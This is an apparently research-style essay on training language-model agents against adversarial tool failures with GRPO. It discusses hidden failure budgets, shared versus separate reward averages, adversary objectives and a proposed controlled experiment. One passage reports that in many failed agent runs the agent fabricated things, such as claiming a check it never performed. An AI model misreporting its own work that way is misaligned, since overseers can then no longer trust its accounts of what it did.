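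The agent can also see earlier failures in its transcript. If every training episode allows at most three failures, the agent may learn to stop checking results after the third, although real services have no such cap. Observation attacks on robots raise the same issue, but error messages are much easier to count than slightly altered sensor readings.

False replies are harder to count. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often six models treated a tool's reply as a problem. They did so in 91.3% of cases when the tool returned an error, 58.8% when it returned a plausible but wrong value, and 26.8% when nothing was wrong.

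To stop the agent from guessing the remaining budget, the designer could draw a new budget for each attempt and keep it hidden. If the budget is equally likely to be any number from zero to five, an agent that has seen five failures knows there won't be a sixth. Suppose the program instead tosses a coin until it lands tails and uses the number of heads as the budget. Half of the attempts then have a budget of zero, a quarter have one, an eighth have two, and so on. However many failures the agent has seen, the chance that the adversary has another is still 50%. The agent could still learn something from the timing of the failures.

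### Harmless and fatal failures

A failure does more harm when the agent can't redo the work. The agent can repeat a search that times out with one more call, but it can't take back an email sent to the wrong customer.

Kraishan's experiment suggests that many single failures are harmless. Each disturbed run had one failure, and the tools worked normally afterwards. Language models behave differently from run to run, so two undisturbed runs of the same task left the systems in the same state only 63.3% of the time. That rate fell to 39.9% when a tool was unavailable for one call in one of the two runs. Timeouts, renamed parameters and false values didn't clearly lower it.

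Tool failures at arbitrary moments often have no effect, so an adversary could do more damage by timing them better. But it may also mean that some tasks have no single tool call whose failure would change the outcome.

When a failure happens may also affect what the agent has to learn. *AndroidFlux* (2026) compares two ways of helping phone-operating agents after a mistake. Returning the agent to the step before the mistake raised success by 8.8 percentage points if the mistake came early, but only 3.4 if it came late. Leaving the mistake in place and supplying one correct recovery action barely helped early in a task, but added 5.9 points late in one. These were the agents' own mistakes, not tool failures, but if tool failures follow the same pattern, an adversary that always strikes late would give the agent little practice in starting again.

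*SSCBench* (2026) notes that two runs can have the same false tool reply and the same outcome even though the agent had different information. In one run, a later tool call might reveal the true value before the agent acts on the false one. In the other, the true value might emerge only afterwards, or never. Penalizing the agent when it had no way to find out teaches it nothing useful and may make it distrust every reply.

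The program should therefore rule out failures that leave no way to recover, either with a checker or with a rule like Schott and colleagues' reward-preserving one.

### Real failures have no aim

An adversary that makes tools fail during the agent's most important calls gives the agent more practice with rare but damaging failures. But it also makes those failures seem more common than they are, because real outages aren't timed to hit important calls.

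Suppose an extra check before a payment lowers the agent's expected reward by 0.02 but saves 0.5 if the payment tool fails. The check is worthwhile if the tool fails more than 4% of the time. An agent trained against an adversary that always makes the payment tool fail will learn to check. If the tool fails only 1% of the time in real use, the check lowers reward by 0.015 on average. Including undisturbed attempts in training reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because even if half of the attempts are undisturbed, the payment would still fail in up to half of all attempts.

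Tool failures are also only part of what goes wrong. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces the faults in a set of recorded failed runs. In 42% of cases, the agent made a wrong decision despite having adequate information. In 26%, it made something up, such as a check it had never done, and in 11% it misread or ignored what it saw. Everything else, including broken tools, accounts for about a fifth. Practice with tool failures might also reduce some of the other mistakes if it teaches agents to check results, but this is speculative.

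### How often GRPO has something to learn

GRPO learns only from groups with mixed outcomes. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n attempts has mixed outcomes is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

The table compares groups of eight, as in Agent-Reflex, with groups of 64, as in NoisyAgent.

| Success rate | Mixed groups, 8 attempts | Mixed groups, 64 attempts |
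|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | nearly 100% |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% |
| 0.02 | 15% | 73% |

If an adversary lowers the agent's success rate from 0.5 to 0.02, the agent learns nothing from 85% of its groups of eight attempts. The same happens when the adversary is too weak and the success rate is 0.98.

In *Bench2Robust*, 38% of the training tasks would have had no variation in reward if only completed tasks had counted. Chen and colleagues therefore give a failed attempt a reward of up to 0.3, depending on the share of the required actions it completed.

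Adding undisturbed attempts can hide how rarely the agent recovers from tool failures. Suppose four attempts in a group face a tool failure and succeed with probability 0.02, while the other four have working tools and succeed with probability 0.8. Nearly every group has mixed outcomes, but in only 8% of groups does any attempt recover from the failure. In the rest, the algorithm mostly compares attempts that had working tools with attempts that didn't. A designer should therefore track the success rate of the disturbed attempts separately.

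### Shared or separate averages

The choice of average also affects how much credit a recovery gets. Suppose half the attempts face a tool failure, and the success rate is 0.2 with a failure and 0.8 without one. The overall average is then 0.5. The table shows each attempt's advantage, which is its score minus the average, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| Attempt | Shared average | Separate averages |
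|---|---|---|
| Succeeds despite a tool failure | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Succeeds with working tools | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Fails after a tool failure | −0.5 | −0.2 |
| Fails with working tools | −0.5 | −0.8 |

A difficult recovery counts no more than an easy success under a shared average, but four times as much under separate averages. Separate averages also give the agent only a small penalty for failing after bad luck.

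*Stratified GRPO* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this difference for agents that answer questions by searching, and shows that a shared average adds a fixed offset to every attempt of the same type. Here the offset is 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.3 for disturbed attempts and +0.3 for undisturbed ones. If a coin toss decides which attempts face a failure, the offsets cancel out over many groups and only add noise. Separate averages reduce the variance of the advantages from 0.25 to 0.16.

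The researchers grouped attempts by the number of searches. Over seven question-answering benchmarks, using a separate average for each group raised one model's average score from 33.3 to 36.7, and blending separate and shared averages raised it to 41.6. A second model's score rose from 29.2 to 39.9 with separate averages and to 40.5 with the blend. The blend helps when a group has only a few attempts, because its separate average is then unreliable.

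Nobody has compared the two kinds of average on tool failures with everything else equal. Dong and colleagues used a shared average and got better results than they did when they reproduced NoisyAgent's training, which uses separate averages. But their method also gives the agent extra guidance on individual choices, so the averages may not explain the difference.

When the adversary learns its timing, whether a tool fails may depend on what the agent does. Suppose a tool fails in 20% of attempts that follow a careful plan, which gives the adversary few good openings, and in 80% of attempts that follow a careless one. With the same success rates as before, careful attempts succeed 68% of the time and careless ones 32%.

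If the program sorts attempts by whether a tool failed and averages each category separately, the careful plan gets no credit for avoiding failures, because both plans do equally well within each category. This follows from a theorem by Zhu and colleagues, who prove that separate averages lead the agent to improve within each category but don't reward it for moving to a better one.

The program should instead sort attempts by something the agent can't influence, such as whether the adversary had any budget at the start. If the two plans are equally common among those attempts, the average is 0.5, so a careful attempt gets +0.18 on average and a careless one −0.18.

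### What the adversary should aim for

An adversary can aim for the lowest success rate, the highest regret or a target success rate. Regret is the gap between the best achievable success rate and the agent's current one. Suppose an agent completes a task 80% of the time with working tools, and the adversary can choose one of four failures. The last column scores how close the current success rate p is to a target of 0.5, using 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

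| Failure | Current success | Best achievable | Regret | Target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early search times out | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.5 |
| Login expires halfway | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.6 |
| File arrives incomplete | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 1.0 |
| Payment service stays down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An adversary trained to minimize the success rate shuts down the payment service, and the agent learns nothing about completing the task. The reward in *AdvSim2Real* has the same weakness, because it gives full credit for turning every success into a failure. The program doesn't check whether the task is still possible after the attack.

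An adversary that maximizes regret chooses the expired login, where the agent has the most to learn. But calculating regret requires the best achievable success rate, which nobody knows in advance. A stronger model's success rate could be used as an estimate, though measuring it would take many extra runs.

A target success rate is easy to measure and leads to the incomplete file. *AdvSim2Real* uses this score to reward the model that writes the training tasks, not the adversary. As a reward for an adversary, it would give the highest score to a failure that leaves the outcome to pure luck. The adversary would keep choosing that failure, even though an agent that succeeds half the time whatever it does has nothing to learn.

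A simpler approach is for the adversary to choose the failure with the lowest success rate among those from which some attempt has recovered. In the example, this also selects the expired login. It needs fewer extra runs than regret, because a single successful recovery shows that recovery is possible. It could still favor failures from which recovery is extremely rare, so the designer would also need to set a minimum success rate.

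### How to limit the number of failures

A count budget makes the adversary choose when to cause failures. But a cap of three failures is severe in a task with five tool calls and mild in one with 50, so the cap should depend on the length of the task. The coin-toss budget described earlier could have a larger average for longer tasks.

A rate budget gives the adversary no control over timing, so it suits a random comparison better than a learned adversary.

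If each perturbation carries a penalty, the adversary causes a tool failure only when that lowers the agent's chance of success by enough to outweigh the penalty. The number of failures then depends on the task, and a task with no decisive tool call has none. There is also no fixed budget, so the agent can't wait for it to run out.

The penalty for each tool failure also limits the average number of tool failures. If the adversary gets 1 when the agent fails and loses c for each tool failure, an optimal adversary loses no more on average than it gains. The average number of tool failures is therefore at most the agent's success rate without disturbances divided by c. With a success rate of 0.8 and a penalty of 0.2, the limit is four per episode. An adversary that is still learning can exceed this limit, so a hard cap would be a sensible safeguard.

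### The decisive experiment

To find out whether learned timing improves training, researchers could train the same model in four ways.

| Training | When tools fail | What a comparison with learned timing shows |
|---|---|---|
| No failures | Never | Whether the failures help at all |
| Random, same number | At random calls, with number and type copied from the learned version | Whether timing matters |
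| Random, same difficulty | At random calls, often enough to give the same success rate as the learned version | Whether harder training alone explains the gain |
| Learned timing | When the adversary chooses | |

For each attempt with learned timing, the program would record the number and type of failures. It would then cause the same failures at random calls in another attempt at the same task, at the same stage of training. All four versions should have the same number of attempts, and the three with failures should have the same share of undisturbed attempts.

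Some planned failures never happen, so copying the plan isn't enough. When Kraishan aimed failures at a particular tool, they occurred in only 71% to 74% of runs, because the agent didn't always call that tool at the right time. Timeouts, which could hit any tool, occurred in 99% of runs. A random failure planned for the twelfth call never happens if the agent finishes after nine. Researchers should match the failures that actually occur and keep every run in the analysis, because discarding runs without a failure would overrepresent long ones.

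The learned adversary needs computing power of its own, so a fair comparison would also show what happens if the random versions use the same amount for extra training.

The test should use natural failures. Researchers could record real outages and replay them with their original timing, regardless of what the agent is doing. If a service was down for 40 seconds, every call to it in that period would fail. This preserves the way failures cluster, which is lost when each call fails independently. Dong and colleagues took their failure types from real logs but inserted the failures at random rather than with their original timing.

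Such a test needs about 1,500 attempts per version to detect a rise in success from 60% to 65%, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of finding a real effect. If only one attempt in five meets a natural failure, getting enough attempts that do takes about 7,300 per version. Each version also needs several training runs, because more test attempts can't measure how much the results vary between training runs.

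Researchers should also test the agents with working tools, and count unnecessary checks and false alarms. An agent that suspects every reply would catch more false replies without being any better at telling them apart from true ones.

If training with learned timing works better than training with the same number of random failures, but not better than training with random failures of equal difficulty, making random failures more common would give the same benefit more easily. If learned timing helps against the adversary's failures but not against recorded outages, the agent has learned the adversary's patterns instead of a general ability to recover.
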